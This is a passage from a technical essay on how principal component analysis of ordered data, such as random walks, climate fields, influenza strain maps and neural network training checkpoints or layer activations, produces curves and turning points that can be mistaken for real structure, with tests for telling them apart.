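The two patterns swapped order in one simulated climate. Shields and colleagues counted swaps in 17 climate models for a similar pair in the Southern Hemisphere, whose shares of variance differ by only one percentage point in the observations. Depending on the model, the patterns swapped in 0% to 93% of runs, though they warn that this rate depends heavily on the sample of runs.

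Counting the periods in each score is a better test for a loop. Even then, the ends of a curve that meet in a plot of two components may be far apart in the others.

### Distances in the full space

An analyst can check whether a path returns to its start by measuring the distance between its first and last items in the original data rather than in the projection. That distance means little alone, so it helps to compare it with the distances between neighbouring items and between items half the ordering apart.

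For a closed staircase of $T$ positions, the squared distance between positions $m$ places apart is $m(T-m)/T$. With twelve months, neighbouring months have a squared distance of 0.92 and opposite months have 3, and December is as close to January as January is to February. In an open staircase the squared distance is $m$, so the two ends are the furthest apart. If similarity fades quickly, the ends of an open ordering may almost touch in the plot even though they are as far apart in the full space as any two unrelated items.

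Moore and Ahmed used the whole relationship between distance and separation to study influenza H3N2, which has circulated in people since 1968. Laboratories measure how well antibodies against one strain block another, and researchers turn the results into distances between strains. An earlier group had drawn a two-dimensional map from such distances. The map predicted held-out measurements with a correlation of roughly 80%, and extra dimensions did not improve the predictions.

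Maps with more than two dimensions don't predict held-out distances for the virus any better than two-dimensional maps do, but this isn't evidence that the virus evolves in a two-dimensional space. Moore and Ahmed got the same result with artificial data from a 100-dimensional walk, building maps from 90% of the distances and predicting the rest.

They then averaged the flu data by year. The first two components formed the usual curve, and the squared distance between years grew in proportion to the time between them, as it does in a walk of very many dimensions. In their simulations, a walk of fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to fit so well. Comparing squared distance with separation also detects the corner path in the table, where the squared distances from position 1 to positions 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 4 and 9 instead of the 1, 2 and 3 that proportional growth would give.

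A path can contain a cycle even if its ends are far apart, as in a spring, which moves forward as it goes round. The distance between two points on such a path dips each time their separation along it reaches a whole number of turns, provided that the forward movement per turn is small compared with the width of the loop. The result also depends on the distance measure. In the shore example, Euclidean distance made the two ends look similar once the rare species there were missing, although the sites at the two ends shared no species.

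### Cutting the window

The cosines stretch to fit whatever range of data PCA is run on, so under the null, PCA of the first half of a path should give a new arch that turns in the middle of that half. The simulated walk turns at position 5 when PCA uses all nine positions and at position 3 when it uses only the first five. The path with a corner turns at position 4 both times. Of the checks on frequency, variance and window, only the window check shows where the real turn is.

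The idea comes from climate science. In the 1970s, C. E. Buell showed that when the correlation between two places depends mainly on the distance between them, the outline of the map largely determines the empirical orthogonal functions. The first has the same sign everywhere, the next ones are gradients from one side to the other, and later ones divide the map into more and more patches. Apart from the first, the same patterns appeared for genes on a grid. The first survives centring for the same reason as the level component of interest rates. Buell compared interpretations that ignore the influence of the outline to children seeing castles in the clouds. Climate scientists call these patterns Buell patterns.

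Michael Richman's 1986 review, *Rotation of Principal Components*, listed this dependence on the shape of the region among the main weaknesses of ordinary components, along with their instability when the analyst uses only part of the region. In the subdomain test, the analyst divides the map, repeats PCA on each part and compares the results with the original. Each part should show its own piece of a pattern that reflects a real feature of the climate. If the pattern comes from the region's outline, each part will instead have a complete new sequence of patterns, starting again with one that has the same sign everywhere.

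Richman's remedy was to rotate the leading components within the space they span until each is concentrated in a smaller area. Shields and colleagues list rotated patterns among the alternatives, but say these patterns still depend on the choice of region. They advise asking whether a pattern makes physical sense before interpreting it.

To test whether a curve is an ordering effect, an analyst has to split the data along the ordering that could have produced it. Shields and colleagues took simulated climates from 1850 to 2100 and computed patterns for sixteen overlapping 100-year periods. The leading Atlantic pattern was stable in all three simulations, with correlations above 0.8 in at least 88% of the comparisons between periods. For the third pattern, the figure was between 30% and 44%. This is useful evidence about change over time, but a Buell pattern would also have been stable because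 every period used the same map, so testing for one requires splitting the map.

Moore and Ahmed propose a stricter version for paths. They compute the components from the first half of a walk and project the second half onto them. Later steps of a random walk should not favor directions that happened to be large earlier, so the variance should spread out. In a uniform 100-dimensional walk, the first component lost most of its advantage, and all the components had roughly equal variance once they divided the second half into pieces of 25 positions and averaged the results. In another walk, movement was ten times as large in 14 of the dimensions, and the same procedure recovered those 14. Splitting by time works where Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation fails, because it tests the components on steps in new directions rather than on new channels that share the smoothness of the old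 ones.

A turning point that stays in place when the window changes can still have several causes. One very large step in an otherwise ordinary walk keeps the turn of PC2 beside it in any window that contains the step. The step is a real event, but it is a change in speed, not direction. Shifted copies of a single bump also keep their shape when the window changes. If the suspected event lies exactly in the middle of the data, it falls at the edge of a window covering either half, so it is better to try several windows, such as the first two thirds and the last two thirds.

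### Simulated comparisons

When no formula fits the data, an analyst can simulate paths with the same order and smoothness but no special shape, and run the same PCA on them. The simulated paths should match the data in at least their number of points, step sizes and smoothness. Short paths put more variance on PC1, a path that slows down crowds its later points together, and consecutive steps in real data often point in similar directions. In *The purposeful drunkard*, Vaintrob notes that walks with momentum or a slowly changing step size produce curves with different shapes than a plain walk does.

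A count of components is easy to misread without a baseline. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) searched for a single input vector that makes a language model reproduce a given text, then repeated the search as they lengthened the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each search started from the previous vector, so the vectors form a path. Across several models with input vectors of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, 30 to 100 components explained 99% of the variance of such a path.

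Even a long random walk needs only about 61 components to reach 99% of the variance, by the formula for perpendicular steps. The average path needed about 33 for SmolLM2-1.7B and about 83 for Llama-3.1-8B, so only SmolLM2's paths were more concentrated than a plain walk. However, the formula assumes steps of equal size, and Tarasov and colleagues describe the real paths as alternating between dwelling and leaping. Simulated walks with the same jumps would be a fairer baseline.

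Rejecting a simulated null shows only that the data differ from that particular simulation. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, followed words through the layers of language models and compared each path with 1,000 random paths that had the same step lengths. Random steps in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so almost none of the simulated angles between consecutive steps fell below 80° or above 100°. In BERT, a model with 12 layers, 45 of 1,100 real angles did. The real paths were also longer for the distance they covered, with an average ratio of 5.29 against 3.42. (For 12 equal perpendicular steps the ratio is $\sqrt{12}$, or 3.46.)

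The comparison rules out steps in independent random directions. The simulated paths match the real ones in step length and number of points but not in smoothness. Even in a flat space, a random process would also give angles below 80° if each step partly continued the last one, and angles above 100° and a longer path if steps partly undid earlier ones.

One way to match smoothness is to take the Fourier transform of each column, keep the strength of each frequency, randomize the phases and transform back. Each simulated column then fluctuates as slowly as the real one, but the columns no longer rise and fall together. This method is weaker for testing cycles, because a real rhythm is strong at its own frequency and so survives in the simulated data.

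### Why shuffling the data misleads

The two most obvious permutation tests for PCA curves both fail. In a permutation test, the analyst repeatedly shuffles some part of the data, recalculates a statistic each time and checks whether the real value is extreme by comparison. These tests are popular because they need no model of the data.

Shuffling the labels doesn't move any points in the plot. Randomly reassigning the years 1900 to 1999 among the 100 points permutes the rows and columns of the Gram matrix together, which leaves the eigenvalues and every point's position unchanged. Only the colours or connecting lines change, so a statistic such as the variance on PC2 has the same value after every shuffle. Shuffling can test whether the order along the curve matches the years, but an ordering effect also produces that match, so the test can't separate it from a real turn or cycle.

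A commenter on Vaintrob's post suggested resampling the data to break its correlations, repeating PCA, and comparing the real eigenvalues with the resampled ones. The usual way is to shuffle each column separately. This is close to parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965 to decide how many components to keep. It suits questionnaires, where each row is a different person and row order doesn't matter.

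For ordered data, separate shuffling also destroys the smoothness within each column. In a purely random walk of 250 positions in 500 dimensions, PC1 explains about 61% of the variance. After separate shuffling, neighbouring positions are unrelated, and PC1 explains between 1% and 2%. The test therefore strongly rejects its null hypothesis, and the random walk's structure appears significant. The test has only detected autocorrelation, meaning that each value resembles the values just before and after it.

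It is better to shuffle the steps between consecutive positions and add them up in the new order to make a new path. If the original path was a random walk with independent steps drawn from the same distribution, every order of its steps was equally likely, so the comparison is fair. The new paths have the same step sizes as the real one, but they don't preserve any gradual change in step size. This test cannot use the distance between the first and last positions, because the steps have the same sum in any order. Shuffling also removes any dependence between successive steps, so momentum alone can make the real path look unusual.

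### Evidence from outside the plot

All of these checks use the same data as the curve. To show that a turn corresponds to an event, an analyst needs a second measurement, made at the same points along the ordering but not derived from the components. A commenter on Vaintrob's post recalled a talk in which PC2 turned at different moments in different training runs. The commenter thought that the turns coincided with the start of overfitting, when a network begins to memorise its training examples, and that the speaker had confirmed this with another measurement, but wasn't sure of the details. Comparing several runs is useful because, if the turn and the outside measurement move together from run to run, the tendency of an artifact to turn at the midpoint of the plot cannot explain the agreement.

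Vaintrob describes a case in which he and Nina Panickssery gave a PCA plot too much weight. They were running a sampler, a program that takes random steps around a trained network's parameters to explore the nearby region. Their other measurements showed that the sampler was stable, but its path formed a smooth, regular shape in the first two components. They concluded that it must be drifting in a direction that did not affect those measurements. Vaintrob later tried PCA on a plain random walk and realised that the shape could appear without drift.

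An intervention tests whether the network uses the curve. The researcher moves activations along it, for example by shifting the point for 1920 to where 1960 lies, and checks whether the output changes to match the new position. Because the leading components contain most of the variance, altering them is likely to disturb a network whatever they represent. It is therefore useful to compare the result with an equally large change in another direction, and a specific predicted answer is better evidence than a general loss of accuracy. Success would show that the network uses the order, but not that the curve is a real turn or cycle.

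Failure would not show that the variable is unimportant either. Tarasov and colleagues rebuilt input vectors from limited numbers of principal components and fed them to Llama-3.1-8B. About 83 components explained 99% of the variance, but the model needed substantially more to reproduce the text almost perfectly, so it depended on directions that the usual plots leave out.

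## Random walks and the curves seen in training trajectories

Training changes a neural network's parameters a little at every step. Checkpoints saved during training form an ordered sequence of points in a space with one dimension per parameter. Because each checkpoint lies close to the one before it, PCA of a training run tends to give a smooth curve whatever the network has learned. Researchers have read such curves as evidence that training stays close to a plane or passes through stages. To judge those readings, we need to compare the curves with what PCA gives for a random walk under the same conditions.

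### How many dimensions a walk needs

If each step of a random walk in $d$ dimensions has an independent random entry in every dimension, the inner product of two steps is a sum of $d$ terms that are as often negative as positive, so its typical size grows only as $\sqrt d$. The squared length of each step grows as $d$, so the cosine of the angle between two steps is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. In 500 dimensions, most pairs of steps are within about 3° of a right angle, and the walk is nearly the staircase of perpendicular steps.

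A walk of 250 steps has more than 31,000 pairs of steps, however, and many small errors could add up to a large one. They mostly don't, and the reason is easiest to see one coordinate at a time. Each coordinate of the walk is an independent one-dimensional walk, which one can write as a sum of the staircase's cosines with random coefficients. Collect the coefficients of wave $k$ from all $d$ coordinates into a vector. If the vectors for different waves were exactly perpendicular, each wave would be a principal component. They are random vectors in $d$ dimensions, so they are nearly perpendicular, and standard perturbation theory gives the typical amount of wave $l$ that leaks into component $k$:

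$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac{kl}{|k^2-l^2|} .$$

The number of steps does not appear. PC1 picks up mainly wave 2, and PC2 mainly wave 3. Adding the leaks from all the other waves gives the total departure of each component from its cosine, relative to the size of the cosine:

| Dimensions | Typical cosine between two steps | Departure of PC1 | Departure of PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 42% | 82% |
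| 25 | 0.20 | 19% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.04 | 4% | 8% |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the approximation is inaccurate when the errors are this large. The table agrees with the plots in *The purposeful drunkard*, where PC2 is mostly noise in the 5-dimensional scribble and almost a pure cosine in the 500-dimensional arch.

Vaintrob's explanation of his plots assumes more dimensions than steps, but he expects the effect to persist unless there are far fewer dimensions than steps. A commenter who had run into the same problem in infectious disease research replied that it persists even when steps greatly outnumber dimensions. The formula supports the commenter, as do simulations by Moore and Ahmed. In those simulations, the scatter of PC1's share depended on the number of dimensions and not on the length of the walk.

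If the steps have variance $s_j$ in dimension $j$, the effective number of dimensions, $(\sum s_j)^2/\sum s_j^2$, replaces $d$ in these formulas. The uneven walk that Moore and Ahmed simulated had 100 dimensions, 14 of them with a hundred times the variance of the rest, and it behaves like an even walk in about 16. A network with 25 million parameters might move in far fewer than 25 million effective dimensions, but a few dozen are enough to produce an arch.

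The same commenter suggested that PCA behaves as people naively expect only when given several independent walks. If many independent walks start from one point, they share no preferred direction, so their pooled variance spreads evenly over the dimensions. Analysing several training runs together is therefore a better test than analysing one, provided that the runs don't share the causes of their movement.

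### Who found it

Researchers in different fields found this result separately. Hess compared the principal components of protein motion with those of random diffusion in 2000, and Bookstein proposed the random walk as a null model for series of fossils in 2012. Moore and Ahmed, who credit Bookstein with the parabola, calculated the share of variance explained by each component in 2017, prompted by a puzzle about influenza. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied the argument to neural networks in 2018 and extended the theory to walks with momentum and walks with a pull towards a centre.

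Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also say they correct errors in Moore and Ahmed's argument, notably in a matrix and in the total variance. However, the current version of Moore and Ahmed's paper gives the correct total variance, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein mistakenly replace it with the uncentred total. Moore and Ahmed's formula for walks of finite length does lack a factor of 3, but the variance shares they give for long walks are correct.

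The number of dimensions needed to describe a trajectory can be uninformative because it depends on the method. A random walk in infinitely many dimensions needs 12 principal components to reach 95% of its variance, but non-metric multidimensional scaling fits the same walk perfectly in one dimension. That method uses only the rank order of the distances between positions. In this walk, the distance between two positions increases with the number of steps between them, so evenly spaced points on a straight line reproduce the ranking exactly.

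Selection can also explain influenza's simple path. *Canalization of the evolutionary trajectory of the human influenza virus* (2011) simulates a virus that leaves immunity behind it, so mutants that continue in the same direction spread better than those that turn aside, and the path stays nearly straight. Unlike a random walk, the simulation gives a reason for the direction of movement, but it also predicts, as Moore and Ahmed do, that the underlying space has many dimensions. On a straight path, squared distance grows with the square of the elapsed time, whereas Moore and Ahmed found that it grows in proportion to time, as expected for a random walk.

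### Drift, momentum and a restoring pull

The steps of training are not purely random. Suppose that each step has a random part of length 1 and a small fixed part of length $\mu$, always in the same direction. Over $T$ steps the fixed parts add up to $\mu T$, while the random parts reach a distance of only about $\sqrt T$. Writing $c=\mu^2T$, the share of variance on PC1 is approximately

$$\frac{5c+6}{5c+10} .$$

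With no drift, this estimate gives the first principal component 60% of the variance, close to the exact 61%. Over 1,500 steps, a drift per step of 6% of the step's length raises that share to 90%. Such a drift would be very hard to see in any single step, yet it would dominate the plot.

When a random walk has a strong drift, PC1 increases steadily with time and PC2 is exactly one period of a cosine, so the plot is still a cup. It differs from the parabola of a walk without drift only near the ends, where it flattens and turns outward. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say in a footnote that PC1 picks out the drift and the other components then behave like a walk without drift. This can't be quite right, because the leading component of a walk without drift is half a period of a cosine, which has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line, and the scores on different principal components are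 always uncorrelated. Since PC1 is already a straight line, PC2 has to be the walk's next available pattern, a full period.

Many training methods use momentum, meaning that each update carries over a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous one. The formula that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive for the variance of component $k$ splits into two factors,

$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{4\sin^2(\varphi/2)}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\gamma^2-2\gamma\cos\varphi},\qquad \varphi=\frac{\pi k}{n} .$$

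The left-hand factor comes from the plain walk. The other is a filter that leaves slow waves alone and weakens fast ones, because momentum smooths the path. Momentum doesn't change the leading components' shares of the variance in a very long walk, where those components are all slow, but it raises them in a shorter one. With $\gamma=0.9842$, the value used to train the larger network below, an update's influence lasts about 63 steps, and PC1's share in a window of 1,500 steps rises from 61% to about 68%.

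Late in training, a network often hovers near a minimum of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The slope of the loss then pulls the parameters back whenever they stray. In the simplest model of this, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, each step first shrinks the distance to the minimum by a fraction $\alpha$ and then adds a random step:

$$x_t=(1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1}+\xi_t .$$

In very many dimensions, the random step is nearly perpendicular to the current position, so the squared distance $r^2$ from the minimum becomes $(1-\alpha)^2r^2+1$. It stops changing when

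$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}} .$$

With $\alpha=0.001$ the walk moves away from the minimum for roughly 500 steps and then stays about 22 step lengths away. In one or two dimensions such a walk keeps passing through the minimum. In thousands of dimensions it wanders over a sphere around the minimum and almost never comes near the sphere's centre.

Once the walk has settled, the similarity of two positions is proportional to $(1-\alpha)^{|i-j|}$, which is the exponential kernel with a reach of about $1/\alpha$ steps. The table of reaches given earlier for that kernel therefore applies. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the reach is a tenth of the run, PC1 covers 0.84 of a period, and the arch becomes a horseshoe. A longer run closes the curve further, until it is almost a loop. A researcher could easily take this for a network cycling between states, when all it shows is that the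 network forgets where it was after about $1/\alpha$ steps. (The variance formula that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give for this process contains $2\pi k/n$ where an open path needs $\pi k/n$, and so doesn't reduce to their own result for the plain walk when $\alpha$ is zero.)

Real minima are steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that the steep directions stop contributing early, while the path keeps spreading in the flat ones, so the flattest directions dominate the leading components.

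Step size usually changes during training as well. For a staircase with steps of unequal length, PC2 turns where the running sum of its own scores returns to zero. If the lengths change gradually, this point is close to the checkpoint where the path has covered half of its total length, measured by adding the distances between consecutive checkpoints. If the steps shrink exponentially to a twentieth of their initial length, PC2 turns 22% of the way through the run, when the path has covered 51% of its length. A reader could easily conclude from the plot that something happened early in training, even though the only change was the gradual shrinking of the steps.

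### Paths of network weights

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the loss along the straight line from a network's initial parameters to its final ones. Lorch (2016) proposed running PCA on the checkpoints and drawing the path in the plane of the first two components. Li and colleagues (2018) developed the method while studying the shape of the loss, and noted that most of the variance lies in those two components.

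Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein describe both papers and show why the last observation is weak evidence that training is confined to a plane. A long random walk with no preferred direction has 76% of its variance in its first two principal components, and shorter walks have more. The plane of these components is also an unusual slice through parameter space. If it consists mostly of flat directions, the loss plotted on it will appear to change more gradually than on a random plane.

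To see how far the resemblance goes, they trained two models. One was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, which reached an accuracy of 29.1% after 10,000 steps. The other was a version of ResNet-50, which reached 71.46% on the much larger ImageNet collection after 150,000 steps. They recorded the parameters at every one of the first, middle and last 1,500 steps, and at every hundredth step of the whole run. ResNet-50 has too many parameters to record in full, so they projected them onto 30,000 random directions. This changes the PCA plot little, because the plot depends only on distances and random projections roughly preserve distances.

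The linear model's path was at first more directed than a random walk. By the middle of training, the variances of the components after PC1 had flattened out, as they do for a walk that is pulled back toward a fixed point. ResNet-50 was closer to a plain random walk, and its variances followed the random-walk curve except for that of PC1, which was larger than the curve predicts, especially at the end of training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein conclude that the distribution of variances resembles that of a random walk with drift.

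Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also found that ResNet-50's path was almost the parabola of a random walk, but turned slightly outward at the edges. Strong drift causes this kind of outward turn, so the curve's shape and the size of PC1 both suggest drift. Over the whole of training, both models gave long-tailed curves that resembled those of a random walk with shrinking steps. For a more exact comparison, they trained a linear regression model on synthetic data, measured how fast its steps shrank, and simulated a 10,000-dimensional random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The two gave very similar plots.

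ResNet-50 learned to recognise most of the photographs it was tested on, so it was not wandering at random. But the curves of PC2, PC3 and later components look much the same whether or not the network is learning. The information specific to training is in the direction and size of the drift, which one can measure without looking at the shape of a curve.

### Turning points and stages of training

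Several researchers have used PCA to study whether training passes through distinct stages. They usually apply it to a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs rather than to its parameters, so each checkpoint is a point in the space of behaviours. A turning point in the plotted trajectory then looks like the end of a stage.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues argued in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, develop in stages. Bends in a plot would be weak evidence of stages on their own, because random walks produce them too. But the researchers also used a theory of the geometry of the loss to detect the formation of internal structures that a random walk would not produce, such as induction circuits, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in a text.

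A follow-up paper with some of the same authors, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), handled the problem explicitly. The team trained 24 small transformers on sequences of number pairs. A hidden rule with eight coefficients generated each sequence, and the network had to predict the second number in each pair from the pairs before it. The number of rules in the training data, $M$, ranged from one to unlimited across the networks.

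A network can solve this task by memorising the $M$ rules and working out which one applies, or by performing ridge regression, which estimates the rule from the sequence itself and so also works for rules not seen in training. Memorising gives slightly better predictions on the training rules. Earlier work found that for intermediate values of $M$ the networks first approach ridge regression and later move away from it.

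Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions on 512 sequences at 2,203 checkpoints and ran PCA on all the networks together. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance, far below the 76% they explain for a single random walk. When the number of rules $M$ was between 16 and 128, the network's path bent towards the point for ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation. With fewer rules, the path went straight to memorisation, and with more, it went to ridge regression and stayed there.

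In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues warn that the turning points of such curves need not come from anything meaningful in the data. They accept theirs only because it agrees with a separate measurement, the networks' error on sequences made from new rules. For intermediate $M$, this error fell as the networks approached ridge regression and rose as they moved away from it, and its minimum coincided with the turn in PC2.

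This is good evidence for two reasons. The minimum error on other inputs moved from step 2,570 at $M=16$ to step 9,200 at $M=64$ and step 14,700 at $M=128$, though every network trained for 150,000 steps and saved its checkpoints at the same steps. The order of the checkpoints alone does not explain why a turn in the plot would follow that minimum over such a range. Carroll and colleagues also measured, without using the projection, how far the networks' predictions were from those of ridge regression, so the closeness does not depend on two components that leave out most of the variance.

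The new-rule error excludes PCA as the cause, but it can't exclude every shared cause because it comes from the same networks as the plot. PC1, which is easier to explain, followed the networks' loss on the sequences used for the plot, as one would expect of a component that mostly reflects training progress.

The curves depended on the choice of checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues had combined evenly spaced checkpoints with logarithmically spaced ones, which are much denser early in training. The logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone gave curves similar to those from the combination, but the evenly spaced ones alone gave rather different curves.

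The position of a turn on the plot depends partly on when the researcher saved the network. With evenly spaced checkpoints, PC2 of a plain random walk turns halfway through. If the checkpoints are logarithmically spaced and the last comes 400 times as late as the first, PC2 of the same walk turns 26% of the way through, because late checkpoints are far apart in time and the walk moves far between them. The checkpoint schedule doesn't shift the minimum of an error curve in this way, though it limits how precisely the minimum can be located.

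### Murfet's conjecture

Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote both of these papers, defended turning points in the comments on *The purposeful drunkard*. He conjectured that if a process develops in stages, PC1 will tend to become a "developmental clock" and PC2 will turn near the midpoint of the development. Later components would divide the range further, as in a binary tree, and so help to locate the stages. He said that this seemed to hold in some systems he had studied, but his proof was incomplete, and he did not claim any general link between the midpoint and a sudden change.

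The staircase with unequal steps supports part of the conjecture. PC2 turns near the middle of the distance travelled, which is a reasonable measure of development because a network that learns quickly usually moves quickly. But PC2 also turns near the middle of the distance travelled in a random walk whose steps grow or shrink, and such a walk has no stages. A turn can therefore show when half of the movement was complete, but it does not show that a stage ended there.

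The turn can mark a boundary only if something moves it away from the halfway point. A change of direction can do this, as it did for the path with a corner in the previous section. Murfet's conjecture is therefore most plausible for networks that move steadily in one direction and then steadily in another, as those of Carroll and colleagues did for intermediate $M$, and least plausible for networks whose direction keeps changing a little. One can tell which case applies by comparing the turn with the halfway point of the distance travelled. If they coincide, the turn is no evidence of a boundary, although there might still be one.

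### Samplers that seem to drift

The local learning coefficient, the geometric measure used in this line of work, also depends on a random walk. It estimates how complex a trained network is from the average rise in loss at parameters near the trained ones. Researchers find these parameters with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that combines the slope of the loss with random noise. Carroll and colleagues use a version with an extra term that pulls the sampler back towards its starting point.

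A noisy walk with a pull towards a centre is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, at least where the loss is roughly flat or bowl-shaped. PCA of its path should give a smooth curve even when the sampler is working correctly. Vaintrob and Panickssery misread plots from this kind of sampler as signs of a hidden drift. Vaintrob recalls that their curves were slightly more elaborate than a plain walk's. A restoring pull might explain this, but he doesn't describe the curves in enough detail to check.

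The mistake matters more here than in an ordinary plot, because a researcher who thinks the sampler is unstable may change its settings until the plot looks random, which could spoil a sound measurement. A better check, based on the theory, is to record the sampler's distance from its starting point. This distance rises and then levels off in a settled sampler, but keeps rising in one that drifts without limit.

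### PC1 in transformer weights

Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, trained an 8-layer transformer with 51 million parameters on short stories, together with a small memory task. Training lasted 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 200. Xu ran uncentred PCA on the parameters' displacement from their starting values. PC1 held 78–81% of the squared displacement in every layer of both training runs. Xu calls this direction the backbone and describes the path as overwhelmingly one-dimensional.

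Xu skipped centring on the grounds that it would remove the steady drift. But centring leaves all movement between checkpoints as it was and changes only the baseline. Without centring, the starting point stays at zero and every later position counts as displacement from it, which favours PC1 even if the steps have no common direction. For a long random walk, the uncentred share of component $k$ is

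$$\frac{8}{\pi^2(2k-1)^2},$$

or 81% for PC1 and 9% for PC2. The measured values are what a walk without any drift would give.

Xu also analysed all the layers together after scaling each displacement to length 1, so that late checkpoints would not count more than early ones. PC1 then explained about 71% of the variance and PC2 about 12%. The same calculation for a driftless random walk gives 69% and 13%.

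Other measurements in the paper need the same baseline. The parameter changes over 200 steps had cosines of up to 0.32 with the backbone, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions, but the backbone is computed from those same changes. In a driftless walk of 50 equal steps, the cosine between a step and PC1 starts at 0.2 and declines to zero, so the method itself produces much of the alignment. Xu's comparison of neighbouring time windows, which gave similar backbones, has a similar flaw, since displacements measured from the start of training share most of their steps.

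Comparing two separate parts of a run gives better evidence of real structure. Xu computed one backbone from the first 4,000 steps and another from the later steps, measured from step 4,000. In a random walk with this many parameters, the two would be almost perpendicular because they have no steps in common. The absolute value of their cosine was 0.32 in both runs.

The shared direction need not reflect steady progress. Movement along the overall backbone reversed direction at about step 5,100, so the network may have been partly retracing its path. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter at each training step, would have that effect. At the strength and peak learning rate that Xu used, it would halve a parameter in about 1,400 steps if nothing offset the decay, so it would pull parameters back toward zero over much of a 10,000-step run.

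Xu attributes the backbone to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Changing one of its settings from 0.99 to 0.8 lowered PC1's share of the variance only from 68% to 63%. Setting it to zero lowered the share to 52%, but the parameters then moved about 2,000 times as far and the network failed at the memory task, so the comparison is not between two working networks. With a simpler optimizer the paths were nearly straight, so one direction dominated even more. These experiments show that the optimizer affects the path, but not that a share of 80% is evidence of a special direction.

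### Diffusion in Pythia's weights

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They fitted the squared distance between checkpoints to a power of the number of training steps between them. A random walk gives a power of 1. From step 120,000 to 130,000, the fitted power for the weights was between 0.83 and 1.1 in models of five sizes.

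The late weights therefore nearly meet the condition under which PCA gives cosines. A smooth curve in a PCA plot of that part of training would carry almost no information about what the models were learning, and Kishino and colleagues' power law already describes how the weights move.

Kishino and colleagues repeated the measurement for behaviour, representing each checkpoint by the probabilities it gives to 10,000 texts. The power was only 0.15 to 0.33, so the models' outputs hardly moved away even while their weights continued to spread. They suggest this is partly because different sets of weights can implement the same behaviour. Since the distance between outputs levels off almost at once, a PCA of the outputs should spread the variance over many components, and the first two should show much less of the path than they do for the weights.

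Kishino and colleagues also plotted the paths of the models' behaviour with t-SNE, which keeps similar items close together but does not preserve large distances. The paths appeared to jump in places, which the researchers treat as a limitation of the plot because the jumps are less marked in three dimensions. Their appendix also discusses possible sources of "oscillatory artifacts". One of its figures plots PC2 against PC3 for the later checkpoints of a single model, after t-SNE has reduced them to three coordinates.

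The theory of near-perpendicular steps does not apply to a path in three dimensions, but a smooth path can still easily loop or oscillate on a plot of its principal components. PC1 follows the direction in which the path through the t-SNE map varies most, and PC2 and PC3 capture the remaining bends. Comparing the model's probabilities at the two checkpoints would show whether its behaviour actually returns to an earlier state.

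## Curved paths through layers, reasoning steps and diffusion sampling

Most current language models are residual networks. Each layer reads the current activations, computes an update and adds the update to them. Write $x_0$ for the activations that represent a word on entry and $f_l$ for the update from layer $l$. After $l$ layers the activations are

$$x_l=x_0+f_1+f_2+\dots+f_l .$$

In a residual network, the hidden state is a running sum of the layers' updates, like the position of a random walker that takes one step per layer. *The purposeful drunkard* therefore uses a random walk as the null hypothesis for plots across layers. Trained updates are not random, but they will still form an arch if they are similar in size and nearly perpendicular to each other, as unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are.

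### What the null predicts for 12 and 32 layers

A path through 12 layers has 13 positions, because $x_0$ counts as one, and a path through 32 layers has 33. The formula for equal perpendicular steps gives these values:

| | 12 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on PC1 | 61% | 61% |
| Variance on PC2 | 16% | 15% |
| Variance on PC3 | 7% | 7% |
| Layer at which PC2 turns | 6 | 16 |
| Layers where PC2 has the opposite sign to its ends | 3 to 9 | 8 to 24 |

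PC1 grows with depth. In the larger model, PC2 changes sign at layer 8, peaks at layer 16 and changes back after layer 24. Every layer in this path adds a new vector of the same length, so no distinct process runs in the middle of the network, though a reader could easily conclude from PC2 that one does.

A turn in PC2 away from the middle layer is also weak evidence that the layer is special. If the updates grow steadily until the last is twenty times as long as the first, PC2 turns 78% of the way through, near layer 25 of 32. This is the training path with shrinking steps, in reverse. An analyst has to measure the lengths of the updates before interpreting the layer where PC2 turns.

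*The purposeful drunkard* says that a random-walk pattern across layers means the analyst has found no pattern in how the layers process the data. The plot indeed shows no such pattern, but the layers may still be doing something specific. A network whose layers each write a new piece of information in a new direction would also have perpendicular updates, as a random walk does.

### Turning angles in language models

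Di Sipio and colleagues compared real layer paths with random paths of the same step lengths in BERT, as described earlier, and in a dozen other models. They tested angles and path lengths, so the comparison can't show whether the PCA plot of a real path differs from an arch.

DistilRoBERTa, which has 6 layers, departs most clearly from a random walk. Of 500 angles between consecutive updates, 193 were below 80° and none was above 100°. The words ended closer to their starting points than random steps would have left them, with a path 3.73 times as long as the distance from start to end, against 2.28 for random steps. Updates that partly continue the previous one should carry a word further, not less far, than random steps. Later layers must therefore remove some of what earlier, non-neighbouring layers added, which neither perpendicular steps nor momentum predicts.

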